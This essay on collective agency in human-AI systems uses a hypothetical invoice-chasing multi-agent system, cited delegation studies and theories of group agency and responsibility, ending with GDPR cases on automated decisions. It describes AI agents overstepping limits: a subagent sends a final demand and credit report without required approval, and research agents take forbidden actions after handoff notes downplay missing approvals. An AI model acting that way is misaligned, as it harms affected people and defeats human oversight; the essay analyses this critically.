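# Collective Agency in Human–AI Systems: Who Acts When AI Directs the Work

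## What stands between a task and the people in charge of it

Collective agency is the capacity of several parties to act together so that the action belongs to the group, or to its members jointly, rather than to any one of them. Philosophers developed the idea with committees, companies and crowds in mind. Many organisations now contain a different kind of group, in which people set goals and approve results while AI systems divide up the work, pass the parts to other AI systems and carry them out. When such a group does harm, or does something that deserves credit, it can be hard to tell whether a person, the firm, a model or the whole arrangement acted. Theories of group agency offer several answers, which are easier to judge after seeing how such a group works. A routine office job is enough to show this.

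Suppose a wholesaler of floor tiles has forty customers with overdue invoices. Its finance manager tells an AI system to settle the invoices by Friday, but to send no final demand over a disputed bill without the manager's approval. One customer, a café, has refused to pay because a third of its tiles arrived broken. On Thursday the café gets a final demand that the finance manager never saw. The system also reports the debt to a credit agency, and the café's bank refuses it a loan.

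### The layers

The bottom layer is a model, a very large set of numbers fixed by training. It does nothing until a computer runs it, and then it predicts what comes next in a given text. Each running copy is called an instance and has its own context, which is the text it has to work from. Thousands of instances can share one model at once, but none has access to another's context.

An instance only produces text, so it needs other software to send a letter. *Scaling Managed Agents*, by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, provides terms for this software. The harness is the loop that calls the model and routes its requests to tools. In the example, those tools would be the ledger, the firm's email account and the credit agency's reporting form. The sandbox is the closed-off environment where the model's code runs and its files change. The session is a log of everything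 that has happened, and the software never deletes from it.

A good deal of the system's conduct depends on these arrangements. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that in many current agents, ordinary code outside the model handles permissions, stopping, retries and memory, and that the same model can be dependable or erratic depending on how engineers set up that code. In one small example, Anthropic's engineers added resets to the harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as its context filled, then found that Claude Opus 4.5 didn't need them. Whether the wholesaler's system can send a final demand without a person clicking to approve it is likewise a permission setting, not something the model learned in training.

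If one instance worked through all forty invoices, its context would fill with forty sets of letters, which takes more computation and tends to make models less accurate. The common alternative is to divide the work among several agents. An agent, in this engineering sense, is a model in a harness, pursuing a goal with tools. One agent, the orchestrator, divides the task and assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents, each of which starts with a fresh context. The orchestrator and its subagents make up the executive layer, the AI systems between the task and the people in charge of it. This layer turns a goal into steps, assigns the steps and carries them out.

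The wholesaler probably owns none of this and instead rents a platform, a hosted service on which another company runs the agents. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an arrangement in which the customer defines the task, the tools and the guardrails, and Anthropic runs the agent. So there is more than one principal, meaning a person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, lists Anthropic, the operators who build on its interface, and the end users as principals. For the tile invoices, these are the developer, the wholesaler and the finance manager.

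### One instruction down, one result back up

The orchestrator receives the finance manager's full sentence, but the subagents never see it. Each subagent works from a brief the orchestrator writes, and details get lost or changed when it writes that brief.

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, built this structure with four models from 2025. The orchestrator and subagents ran on the same model in separate contexts, and their job was to look up simple facts, such as publication years and the ages of Nobel laureates. When asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, OpenAI's GPT-5 as orchestrator told its subagent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The subagent returned 2015, the correct year for the song. On facts from before the models' training ended, a single agent with its own web search and a system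 that had to delegate both scored 77 per cent. On newer facts, the single agent scored 75 per cent and the delegating system 66. Rewriting probably accounts for part of that gap, since orchestrators add detail even to titles too new for them to recognise. When GPT-5 specified what sort of work a new title was, it was right 4 to 6 per cent of the time. Delegation does not always reduce accuracy (one of the four models, Alibaba's Qwen3, did better with forced delegation in six conditions out of eight), and newer models may rewrite less. But an orchestrator can rewrite "settle" in the same way, because the word can mean collecting in full or accepting a reduced sum. If it picks one meaning, the subagent cannot tell from its brief that the other was possible.

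An orchestrator can also leave out a detail, such as the condition about disputed bills. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models build AI agents, counted the builds in which the orchestrator had a detail that the finished product needed but never included it in a message to any subagent. This happened in at least 29 of 292 builds, since the count excludes details that the orchestrator passed on too late. The problem was concentrated in builds for compliance review, where those with such an omission scored 0.18 on average and the rest scored 0.44.

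If it does get through, one subagent might read the café's letters, find the dispute and write a note for another subagent that handles the sending. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested what happens to such a finding. In 1,296 trials, a reviewing agent correctly spotted an unmet condition, such as a missing approval, and a separate agent then chose an action based only on a handoff note. When the note included the full finding, the second agent never took the forbidden action. When the note described the unmet condition as someone else's responsibility, the agent took the forbidden action in 61 per cent of trials. In the paper's main example, the note mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality, and the agent acknowledges the gap and sends the document anyway. Adding a plain stop label to the notes cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81 per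 cent to zero, while adding only the fact that a condition was unmet left it at 73 per cent.

These rates don't show how often the same thing happens in offices. The tasks were synthetic, Sun and colleagues chose conditions that would stress-test the finding, and the acting agent was told not to let a caveat alone stop it. The mechanism still seems real, though, and long chains give it more chances to occur. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured six models and traced most of the loss in repeated handovers to agents summarising earlier summaries. That loss disappeared when the agents wrote each summary from the original record.

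Even less information passes back up. In the set-up used by Stojanovska and colleagues, the orchestrator receives a subagent's final answer and none of the steps behind it, so a failed search can look the same as a successful one unless the subagent reports the failure. Where a website had refused access, single agents still got 73 per cent of the items right, while delegating systems got 52 to 54 per cent. The finance manager, one level above the orchestrator, gets a report such as "forty accounts handled, thirty-one paid, nine escalated". The report is accurate but omits the café's dispute, which is recorded only in the session log. Anthropic points out that an engineer can reconstruct a whole run from such a log, but tracing a failure this way takes considerable work and begins after the harm.

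### Trigger, decision, execution, control

Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, break any action in a company into four functions. A trigger starts it, a decision selects what to do, and an execution changes something the company depends on, such as its assets, its suppliers or its relations with customers. Control, which is optional, sets limits on the decision, the execution or both. People and AI systems can divide these functions in any proportion, and the paper calls the result user agency, mixed agency or system agency, depending on how much of the work each does. In one of its two cases, a paint inspection, a car part arrives, a system judges the paint, and the part moves on or is sorted out. A person checks only when the part is of a new type. The other case is choosing a site for a new factory, a rare decision in which mistakes have serious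 consequences. They think full system agency is unlikely in this case because, in their view, AI systems lack the logical reasoning for it and only humans so far have the feel for social norms needed to deal with the stakeholders.

This is a position paper, so the scheme is a way of describing actions, not a finding about them. The scheme's most useful feature here is that the loops nest, so a decision in one can be the trigger for another.

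| Function | The whole job | The café's invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The finance manager's instruction | The orchestrator's brief |
| Decision | The orchestrator plans: remind, wait, escalate | A subagent selects a final demand |
| Execution | Subagents write to forty customers | The subagent sends the letter and files the credit report |
| Control | The finance manager approves the report on Friday | None, because the permission setting lets letters go out unchecked |

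The job as a whole looks like something a person did with a lot of help, but the café's invoice is a complete action that involved no person. Both descriptions are accurate, and a critic or defender of the wholesaler will choose whichever supports their point.

Marx and colleagues define system agency as the case where the AI "primarily bears responsibility" for the loop. That wording conflates doing the work with being accountable for it, and the café is a good reason to keep the two separate.

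### Four questions inside "who acts?"

*Who caused the outcome?* The subagent that sent the letter is the most direct cause. But it would not have sent the letter without the note that played down the missing approval, and there would have been no letters at all without the finance manager's instruction. Any long chain has many causes, so the answer is rarely a single party.

*Who chose it?* The finance manager chose a goal, the orchestrator chose a policy of escalating, and the subagent chose to send this letter to this customer. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes this as the usual division at present: people specify the end, and the system is free to form sub-goals and plans. It treats agency as a set of capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy, that a system can have to different degrees, so we can say a subagent chose something without assuming it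 is conscious. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues more bluntly that when an agent planning a poetry reading settles the venue and the guest list, no human made those decisions, and the simplest description is that the AI did. On either account, the choice of the letter lies in the executive layer. But perhaps nothing in the system chose to send a final demand *over a disputed bill without approval*. The agent that found the dispute did not send the letter, and the agent that sent it worked from a note in which the dispute no longer counted as an obstacle.

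On paper, the finance manager could have stopped the letter, but it was already a day old by the time of Friday's approval. Arbel and colleagues call this kind of control nominal. A person can review every step or shut the agent down, but most software engineers let it finish and step in only if they dislike the end result. Whoever at the wholesaler set the email permissions was better placed to stop the letter, since a check at the last step can work even when every earlier step has gone wrong. When Sun and colleagues left their faulty notes unchanged but told the acting agent to check for authorisation first, forbidden actions fell from 85 per cent to under 2 per cent.

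*Who must answer for it?* The wholesaler, whose name is on the letter, must surely answer to the café. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies, treats accountability as a relation between an actor, who has to explain and justify conduct, and a forum, which can question, judge and impose consequences. So the answer depends on who is asking and about what. The developer can account for the model and its evaluations, the builder of the application for its prompts and logs, the wholesaler for its policies and its division of roles, and the finance manager for the sign-off. None of them sees the whole system. A court might assign responsibility differently, because causal, moral and legal attribution (assigning an act or a failure to a particular party) follow different rules.

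### What counts as one AI agent

It isn't clear what "the subagent" and "the orchestrator" are, though those answers assumed it was. The agents may all be instances of a single model, in which case one could say that the same AI planned the work, misdescribed the dispute and sent the letter.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which of the candidates philosophers have proposed, if any, is a mind. The model is a weak candidate because it is an abstract function that stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves very differently across contexts. A particular piece of hardware is no better, because one conversation may move between data centres and one chip serves many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin think the strongest established candidate is the instance, defined above as the model running on one conversation, wherever the computing happens. The philosopher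 David Chalmers prefers the thread, which stays the same even if the platform switches models mid-conversation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that nothing persists, since only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of the computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that models carry forward far more than the transcript. By their count, a mid-sized model predicting the word after a hundred others draws on 64,000 separate streams of earlier internal results. They also take seriously two newer candidates based on personas, the characters that training and prompts lead a model to adopt.

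The café needs somebody to hold to account, whether or not the AI has a mind. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity this could require. "Thin" identity ties each act of an AI to a human principal. "Thick" identity tells AI agents apart by their goals, so that a penalty lands on the agent that misbehaved. They illustrate the difficulty with identical twins, one of whom always gets the blame. If each twin cares only about herself, punishing the wrong one deters nobody, but if either twin's success pleases both equally, only punishing both will work. Agents should therefore be counted by their goals rather than their bodies. This argument assumes that AI agents have stable goals that a penalty can frustrate, which is easier to believe of a system that runs for months than of a subagent that exists for ten minutes. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom they cite as an opponent,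 holds that the key question for law is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. If he is right, accountability requires only thin identity.

It can be hard to trace an agent to the people responsible for it. Agents copy themselves, work alongside models from other companies and disappear when the job is done, and their owners may prefer that nobody can trace them. The parts of a system can also be replaced during a job. On Anthropic's platform, if a harness crashes, a new one resumes from the log, and if a sandbox fails, the software can create another. After a week, a system that processes invoices may have replaced every running part it started with, and only the log would remain from the first day.

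The remaining candidate is the whole assembly of orchestrator, subagents, software and perhaps the finance manager. Chai and Railton allow for this, remarking that an organised group can consist of agents and also be capable of agency itself. Which candidate counts as the agent affects the remedy. If the developer retrains the model, the change reaches every firm that uses the new version. A new permission setting protects only the wholesaler's customers. Shutting down the instance that wrote to the café would achieve nothing, because it stopped running on Thursday.

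## Theories of group, shared and distributed agency

The wholesaler's people and software can, as a group, be the party that sent the café's letter only if groups can act, and some philosophers deny that they can. Lewis argued shortly after the Second World War that only individuals act and are responsible for their actions. On that view, as Fourie recounts in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), talk of collective agency is at most shorthand for a sum of individual acts. Some philosophers who disagree with Lewis hold that certain groups have beliefs and goals. Others explain joint action by how the members' plans or promises fit together, or attribute the action to people and equipment together. Most of them had human members in mind, so their theories need some adjustment to fit a finance manager working with an orchestrator and a dozen subagents.

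### Groups with beliefs of their own

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the idea of a group agent, a group that has its own goals and beliefs and acts on them. We can then explain its conduct at the level of the group. List defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. This definition doesn't require a brain, so a firm, a court or a state could satisfy it. List holds that such bodies are literally agents, on the grounds that the social sciences treat them as goal-directed and couldn't make sense of their behaviour otherwise.

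A group must keep its beliefs consistent to act on them. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) explains why a group that forms its beliefs by majority vote on each question can end up with inconsistent ones. The paper's example is a court of three judges deciding a contract case, but the same problem can arise in a group of one person and two AI models.

Suppose the wholesaler sends a final demand only if the payment date has passed (p) and the customer has no valid complaint (q). The finance manager and two models each assess whether p holds, whether q holds, and whether both do.

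| | p: payment date has passed | q: no valid complaint | p and q: send the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Yes | No | No |
| Model A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model B | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter is consistent. Model B, for instance, may have found a letter granting the customer more time. But the group contradicts itself by accepting p, accepting q, and rejecting "p and q", a result known as the discursive dilemma. This happens because the majorities for p and for q are different pairs of voters, and only Model A belongs to both.

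A different voting rule won't remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule can always produce complete and consistent group judgments while meeting three conditions. The rule must work for every combination of consistent individual judgments, give every member equal weight, and make the group's verdict on each proposition depend only on the votes on that proposition, in the same way for every proposition. They call the last condition systematicity.

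The table is nearly a proof. Two members accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both p and q". If all members count equally and the same rule applies to all propositions, the three claims must get the same verdict, because each has two votes. Accepting all three is contradictory, and so is rejecting all three, because the group would then have to hold that p and q are both false and both true.

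A group that wants consistent beliefs has to give something up. It could require a larger majority, but with three propositions only a majority of more than two-thirds guarantees consistency. Three voters would then have to be unanimous, and the group would often have no view. It could let one member decide, but it would lose whatever the others know. List and Pettit prefer to drop systematicity. Under a premise-based procedure, for example, the group votes on p and on q and then accepts whatever follows from the results.

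Under this procedure, the wholesaler sends the demand letter, although two of the three members judged that it should not. The finance manager opposed sending it but cast one of the votes that led to that result. A conclusion-based procedure, in which the vote on "p and q" takes priority, would stop the letter, but the group would then have to reject p or q, even though a majority accepted each. In this example, a rule that picks the consistent set of answers closest to the members' votes produces a three-way tie.

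Adding a third condition, r, that the amount on the bill is correct, makes the result more extreme. Suppose the finance manager doubts only q, Model A only r, and Model B only p. Each condition then has two votes out of three, so a group that follows the premise-based procedure sends a letter that none of its members, human or artificial, thought it should send. In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit conclude more generally that a group's judgment on a proposition depends on its members' whole sets of judgments, and that knowing their views on that proposition alone does not generally reveal what the group will conclude.

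*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that this does not show that the group is an agent over and above its members. A group may believe what few of its members believe, and its beliefs may depend on their views about other matters, yet it may still be predictable from its members. The wholesaler's table seems to support this objection, since anyone with all nine individual answers and the voting rule can work out what the group will do.

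Strategic voting adds to the difficulty. If the finance manager cares mainly about stopping the letter and knows that the group uses the premise-based procedure, the obvious move is to vote against p as well. The majority then rejects p and no letter goes out. The manager's wish explains the outcome, and the group supposedly believes that the payment date has not passed, even though two of its three members think it has.

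In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit point out that two groups whose members hold identical views can reach different conclusions because they use different procedures, so an explanation that mentions only the members is incomplete. The philosopher Peter French had made a related argument about corporations. He argued that they turn the acts of individuals into a corporate decision through an organisational chart and a set of rules. The wholesaler's permission setting for emails is such a rule. These arguments don't show that a group has a mind independent of its members, and List and Pettit don't claim that it does. Their case is strongest where the procedure stays the same while the members change, which describes a system of short-lived subagents fairly well.

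Velasquez raised a different objection, which Fourie considers the strongest. He argued that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, whose conscious minds literally contain intentions, while the corporation's own intentions are only "as if". This is persuasive when every member is a person. It is harder to apply to the café, where a subagent chose the letter and the one person involved had tried to rule it out. Velasquez could say that the subagent's intention was also only "as if", but then either the letter did not originate in a conscious mind, or it has to be traced back to someone who never intended it.

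To apply List and Pettit's theory to a case, we can look for a time when the system detected a conflict among its own judgments, resolved it, and acted on the result. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit uses a looser test, which is whether it is useful to treat both the members and the whole as agents. He thinks the field still lacks a good mathematical theory of agents made of agents. The executive layer at the wholesaler does badly on List and Pettit's test because nothing reconciled the two subagents' views of the dispute. A single lapse wouldn't disqualify the system, since people also forget things from one day to the next, but having no means of noticing such conflicts would.

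### What firms and AI systems have in common

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the theory to machines. Firms and AI systems can both be goal-directed agents without being human, and both can do harm that is hard to attribute to any one person. List suggests that we should approach them similarly. A firm is fit to be held responsible if it can make judgments about right and wrong and act on them, has the information it needs, and controls the choice in question. An AI system that met these conditions could also be responsible for what it does, and might hold limited rights and a form of legal personhood. The conditions do not include consciousness, which List thinks could give an AI system a stronger moral status, but he regards that possibility as very hypothetical.

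The comparison fits present AI systems less well, because a firm includes people who understand what it has done wrong and can apologise, change the policy or lose their jobs. List therefore proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it a moral agent or another party has accepted liability. The aim is to prevent responsibility gaps, which are harms for which it seems fitting to hold someone responsible although no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

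*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects to both options. It argues that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that agreements to transfer liability fill a gap only where there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible. If that's right, such an agreement does less than List hopes, because even if it settles who pays, it would not by itself explain why that party deserves the blame.

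Groups made up of humans and AI agents raise a problem about responsibility that neither firms nor machines raise alone. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox starts from the premise that an agent is culpable only if it has some understanding of moral matters, which is why we don't blame a dog for dirtying a carpet. A company has this understanding through its human members, and keeps it when AI agents take over some of the jobs. But Storrs-Fox argues that a group is culpable for a particular act only if it could apply its moral understanding to that act, which requires people to play an appropriate part in bringing the act about.

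Storrs-Fox doubts that we can always respond by blaming only the human members as a group, because they may not form a group agent. A company's left-handed employees, for example, are not a group agent, since they have no goals or coordinated actions apart from the company's. Replacing all the right-handed employees with AI wouldn't turn the left-handed employees into one.

For any act, then, we should ask where a member who understood what was wrong with it could have made a difference. In that paper, Storrs-Fox does not say exactly which roles people must fill. At the wholesaler, the finance manager set a condition on disputed bills but never saw the letter. The mixed group can be to blame for the letter if setting a condition in advance is enough, but probably not if the role has to be closer to the act.

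### Plans that mesh and commitments that bind

The philosopher Michael Bratman explains joint action without positing a group mind. In his account, two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it, each intends this to come about through both their intentions and through sub-plans that mesh, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Sub-plans can mesh without being the same. If one person cares only about the colour and the other only about the price, they can find a paint that suits both. If one insists on painting the whole house red and the other insists on blue, their sub-plans don't mesh, even if both sincerely want to paint the house together.

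Software can meet some of these conditions. Bratman treats intentions mainly as parts of plans. They settle what to do, guide further planning, and stay fixed unless there is good reason to reconsider them. An orchestrator that writes a plan, breaks it into steps and keeps to it has something that serves much of the same function, and it can check whether two subagents' steps conflict.

The other conditions are harder to meet. A subagent told only to write to the café has no information about the forty invoices or the finance manager who wants them settled by Friday. It can't intend that they settle the invoices together, because it has no information about who "they" are. The conditions are closest to being met between the manager and the orchestrator, which has the manager's own sentence in its context. They fail further down the chain.

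Some critics think Bratman's conditions are too permissive. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) reports the example of two people who happen to meet at a bank, each for separate strategic gain, and might satisfy the conditions without truly acting together. These critics require participants to think of the activity as essentially collective, not reducible to individual tasks done in parallel.

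Bratman responds to this kind of worry by saying that merely adjusting to someone else is not enough. Two strangers walking down the same street each adjust to the other to avoid a collision, but neither intends that they walk together. The opposite objection is that his conditions demand too much, since small children act together without such elaborate thoughts. Bratman replies that the conditions are sufficient for shared agency, but that there may be other ways to achieve it. A software subagent's failure to meet these conditions therefore doesn't prove that it has no share in a joint action.

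We can ask whether each party in a case aimed at the joint result and would have changed its part if the other's plan had changed. If the finance manager had decided on Wednesday to write off the café's debt, the subagent would not have changed its part unless someone had rewritten its brief.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks personal intentions alone cannot explain what people owe each other when they act together. If two people are out for a walk together and one strides off without a word, the other has a right to complain. Gilbert explains this right by a joint commitment, which forms when each person openly expresses a readiness to be committed with the other to walking as a body. Each then owes it to the other to do their part, and neither can cancel the commitment alone. Gilbert calls people who are jointly committed in this way a plural subject.

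Bratman has challenged the link between acting together and obligation. Two singers might both announce during a duet that neither is obligated to continue, and they still seem to be singing it together. Gilbert holds that the obligations of joint commitment are not moral, since they exist even when someone agreed under pressure. So perhaps the singers have disclaimed only a moral duty. This defence requires a non-moral kind of obligation, and anyone who finds that idea obscure will probably side with Bratman.

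Joint commitment is a harder condition for software to meet than meshing plans. A model can produce the sentence "I will finish this by Friday" and can redo the work after a complaint. But the finance manager can cancel the job without the orchestrator's agreement, so the commitment isn't joint in Gilbert's sense. And a subagent that stops running when its task ends can't have obligations afterward. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* concedes that a hybrid group with truly binding norms would need something analogous to joint commitment, rather than rules that people impose on an AI.

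To apply Gilbert's theory to a case, we can ask who would have standing to complain of being let down. The wholesaler's manager can be annoyed with the orchestrator, but the firm can properly complain to the company that runs the platform, because neither company can alter their contract alone. So the café's story may well involve a joint commitment between those two companies.

### Ships, guns and networks

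Distributed agency is the view that an action belongs to a network of people and devices, none of which performs it alone. Much of its appeal comes from studies of skilled work. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how the navigation team of a US Navy ship found the ship's position near land. Sailors on either side of the ship took bearings on landmarks through telescopic instruments. Another sailor timed and recorded the bearings, and a plotter drew them as lines on a chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position, and the team repeated the process a few minutes later.

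No one on the team computed the ship's position alone, and the equipment did part of the work. The chart, for example, turned a problem in trigonometry into one of drawing lines. When the gyrocompass failed on the way into harbour, the team had to correct the bearings by hand. Over several dozen attempts they settled into an efficient way of dividing the arithmetic, which they were using before any of them could have described it. A description of each sailor's intentions would leave out the organisation that produced the position.

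Hutchins was writing about thinking, and the sociologist Bruno Latour did more to extend the idea to action. In the debate over whether guns or people kill, Latour attributes the action to the person and the gun together. He argues that a person with a gun is a different actor from the same person without one, because the gun opens up goals the person might not otherwise have had. The gun, too, is different in someone's hand than in a drawer. Similarly, he attributes flying to planes, airports and ticket counters as well as to pilots.

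This approach has a clear advantage in the café case. The wording of a handoff note, a permission setting and an email account each affected what happened, and an explanation restricted to people would miss most of them.

Attributing agency to a network becomes a problem when someone has to answer for the result. A network can't apologise or explain itself any more than a chart or a permission setting can, and it has no spokesman and often no clear boundary. Figà-Talamanca's *From AI to Octopi and Back* describes Latour's notion of agency as a special sort of causal efficacy. If agency amounts to that, then by finding that the network acted we learn only that many things contributed to the outcome, which we already knew.

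*The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency* (Hanson, 2008) accepts this consequence and argues that if broader agencies made up of people and things explain what happens, then moral responsibility should belong to those agencies too. Hanson answers objections based on intention and desert with a consequentialist view, on which moral responsibility is a kind of causal responsibility.

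This makes Hanson's position consistent, but the position is better suited to deciding what to change than whom to blame. If moral responsibility is one form of causing things, the café's bank, which relied on a credit report in good faith, belongs to the extended agency that did the harm, and it isn't obvious how its responsibility would differ from that of whoever set the permissions.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi defines a distributed moral action as a good or bad outcome that arises from many local interactions, each of which may be morally neutral. In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), he proposes that every agent whose contribution was causally relevant should bear full responsibility for the outcome, whatever it intended, unless there is a reason to exempt it. He models this on strict liability, the legal rule under which a party can be liable without having been careless. If all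 the agents know in advance that they will be held responsible in this way, they all have a motive to prevent harm.

Floridi defends holding blameless contributors fully responsible, which may seem unfair, on the grounds that the purpose is to improve the network and that being responsible without fault is not the same as being guilty. This is reasonable where the contributors can learn and adapt. It has little effect on a subagent that has already shut down, so in practice the incentive has to reach the people and firms behind the software. These theories suggest testing each component in turn by asking whether the harm would still have happened without it and, if not, whether it can respond to being held responsible. In the café's case, the handoff note, the platform company and the wholesaler all made a difference to the harm, but of these only the platform company and the wholesaler can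 respond to being held responsible.

### Machines under supervision

This leaves open whether the software is itself an agent. In an influential 2004 paper, Floridi and Jeff Sanders set three conditions for an artificial agent. It must be interactive, meaning that it and its environment affect each other; autonomous, meaning that it can act without direct outside control; and adaptive, meaning that it can adjust its behaviour based on experience. A self-driving car that learns of an obstacle and changes its route without telling the driver seems to satisfy all three, as does a subagent that reads a ledger, decides on a letter and tries again when the email bounces.

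Figà-Talamanca objects that an octopus's tentacle satisfies them too. About three-fifths of the animal's nervous system lies in its tentacles. When an octopus fetches an object, the tentacle itself controls where it bends, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. Still, we say that the octopus fetched the object, because the tentacle's movements only make sense as part of what the whole animal is doing. Figà-Talamanca concludes that we should likewise relate an AI system's behaviour to the people who interact with it or to the wider system it works in, and calls such AI systems "responsive and contested scaffolds". They are contested because it can be hard to say whose action it is when someone acts through them.

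The tentacle comparison fits a subagent better than an orchestrator. A subagent gets its purpose from a brief and has little to do outside it. Unlike a tentacle, an orchestrator that turns "settle the invoices" into a policy of escalation contributes part of the purpose itself.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm takes a middle position in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018). He argues that machines can act, in the sense that they pursue goals in a limited domain, based on representations and within rules. But they defer to people who supervise them and can stop them or take over. They lack responsible agency, which includes the ability to understand criticism of one's actions and to defend or change one's conduct in response. A person and a machine can therefore collaborate, but the person remains the principal agent.

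Nyholm imagines an adult and a child who rob a bank together on the adult's initiative. The child does act, and does most of the work, perhaps nearly all of it, but the adult is the one to hold responsible. Likewise, the division of work between a machine and its user doesn't determine who is responsible. This is a useful corrective to the tendency, seen in the scheme of Marx and colleagues, to assign responsibility according to the share of the work.

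One objection is that supervision can be what Arbel and colleagues call nominal, as the finance manager's was. It seems harsh to call someone the principal agent of a letter because they had the power to stop it, when they had no occasion to use that power.

Nyholm could offer some reply, because the supervisor doesn't have to be the user. To find the responsible person, Nyholm asks who can start, stop or take over the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to monitor it, and who understands in general terms how it works. With a car, the answers may all point to the driver, or they may point to a manufacturer that monitors the fleet and updates the software.

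These questions work well as a test, but in the wholesaler's case each has a different answer. The system roughly follows the finance manager's preferences. Whoever set the email permissions could have stopped the letter. The platform company is best placed to understand how the orchestrator writes its briefs. On Nyholm's view, we should look for a human principal, but none of these candidates supervised the letter as the adult supervised the child. We can safely say that the machine acted under supervision only if some person's actual control extended to the act in question.

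### Hybrids as collective agents

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* goes further than Nyholm and argues that people and AI systems can together form a new kind of collective agent. It claims that older theories make a category mistake when they look for consciousness or intentions in the parts. On its account, the integrated whole counts as an agent if it meets three functional criteria.

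Goal alignment requires the parts to share a unified set of goals. Functional complementarity means each side contributes what the other lacks, as when a doctor's judgment about a patient combines with a system's ability to find patterns in thousands of scans. Stable interactivity means the connection lasts and recovers from errors, and both sides adapt.

These criteria are meant to distinguish hybrids from typical multi-agent systems and from organisms. In a typical multi-agent system, such as a set of trading programs that share market data, the components may be agents but the whole has no unified goal. In an organism, the whole is an agent but the cells are not. In a hybrid, the whole is an agent, and the human members remain agents too and keep control over its goals. The paper's example is a flood rescue in which drones and human operators depart from the standard protocol because evacuating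 people immediately would save more lives.

The most serious objection is that the criteria admit too much, a problem known as cognitive bloat. A scholar writing a paper constantly consults Google and Wikipedia. Both contribute to the task, supply what the scholar lacks and are reliably available, so Google's servers would seem to be part of the scholar's mind. The philosopher Robert Rupert made a similar point with a phone book. He added that notebooks don't behave like memory, because old memories interfere with new ones, while notebook entries don't interfere with each other.

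The reply is a stricter standard, under which a component belongs to the agent only if it is inseparable from how the system processes information and indispensable to what the system can do. Anything else is a tool. The paper adds that, unlike a notebook and its user, an AI system and its user change in response to each other.

This helps, but not enough. A search engine may be indispensable to a scholar, and almost any component is separable if someone is willing to replace it. Hardly anything is inseparable on a platform where a new harness can resume from the log after a crash. The claim about mutual change also needs care, since use normally changes the context, not the model. The paper's examples also conflict. It treats a radiologist and a tumour-detecting system as a case of real integration, but says elsewhere that diagnostic AI lacks the deep integration, which it calls strong equivalence,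 that a collective agent requires.

The paper's goal alignment criterion also seems to exclude some collective agents. The paper defines goal alignment as a deep integration of human values with the AI's objectives, which requires the AI to act consistently in line with society's ethical norms. A gang that used AI agents to run a fraud could be tightly integrated and very effective but still fail this criterion. It seems odd to deny that the gang is a collective agent just because its aims are bad. List and Pettit's theory handles the case better because it requires only that a group agent's attitudes be coherent and that it act on them.

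Applying the three criteria as a test means checking whether the people and the AI pursued the same goal, whether each depended on the other for something essential, and whether they kept correcting each other during the work. The wholesaler's system meets the second criterion, since neither the finance manager nor the software alone could have handled forty accounts by Friday. It fails the third because there was only one instruction at the start and one report at the end. As for the first, the manager wanted the invoices settled and disputed bills set aside, but by Thursday the subagent writing to the café was pursuing only half of that goal.

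## How European courts located the decision behind a credit score and a driver's dismissal

The café's bank refused it a loan after the wholesaler's software had reported the disputed bill to a credit agency. If the owner complained, the bank could say it had relied on the agency, and the agency could say the bank had decided. European courts ruled on two disputes of this kind in 2023. In one, a lender refused a loan after another company had computed a credit score. In the other, software flagged drivers for fraud, and the ride-hailing company Uber closed their accounts after a staff review.

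Both cases depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then there must be safeguards, which normally include the chance to have a human intervene, to give one's own side and to contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR protects people, not companies, so the café's owner could use these rights only if the data were about the owner personally.

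### A score that banks nearly always follow

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It estimates the probability that someone will repay a loan by placing them in a group of people with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as the group has. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

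This defence has some merit, because the bank chooses the lowest score it will accept, and two banks could treat the same score differently. On this view, the score is preparation, like a surveyor's report before a house purchase, and the bank makes the decision when it refuses the loan.

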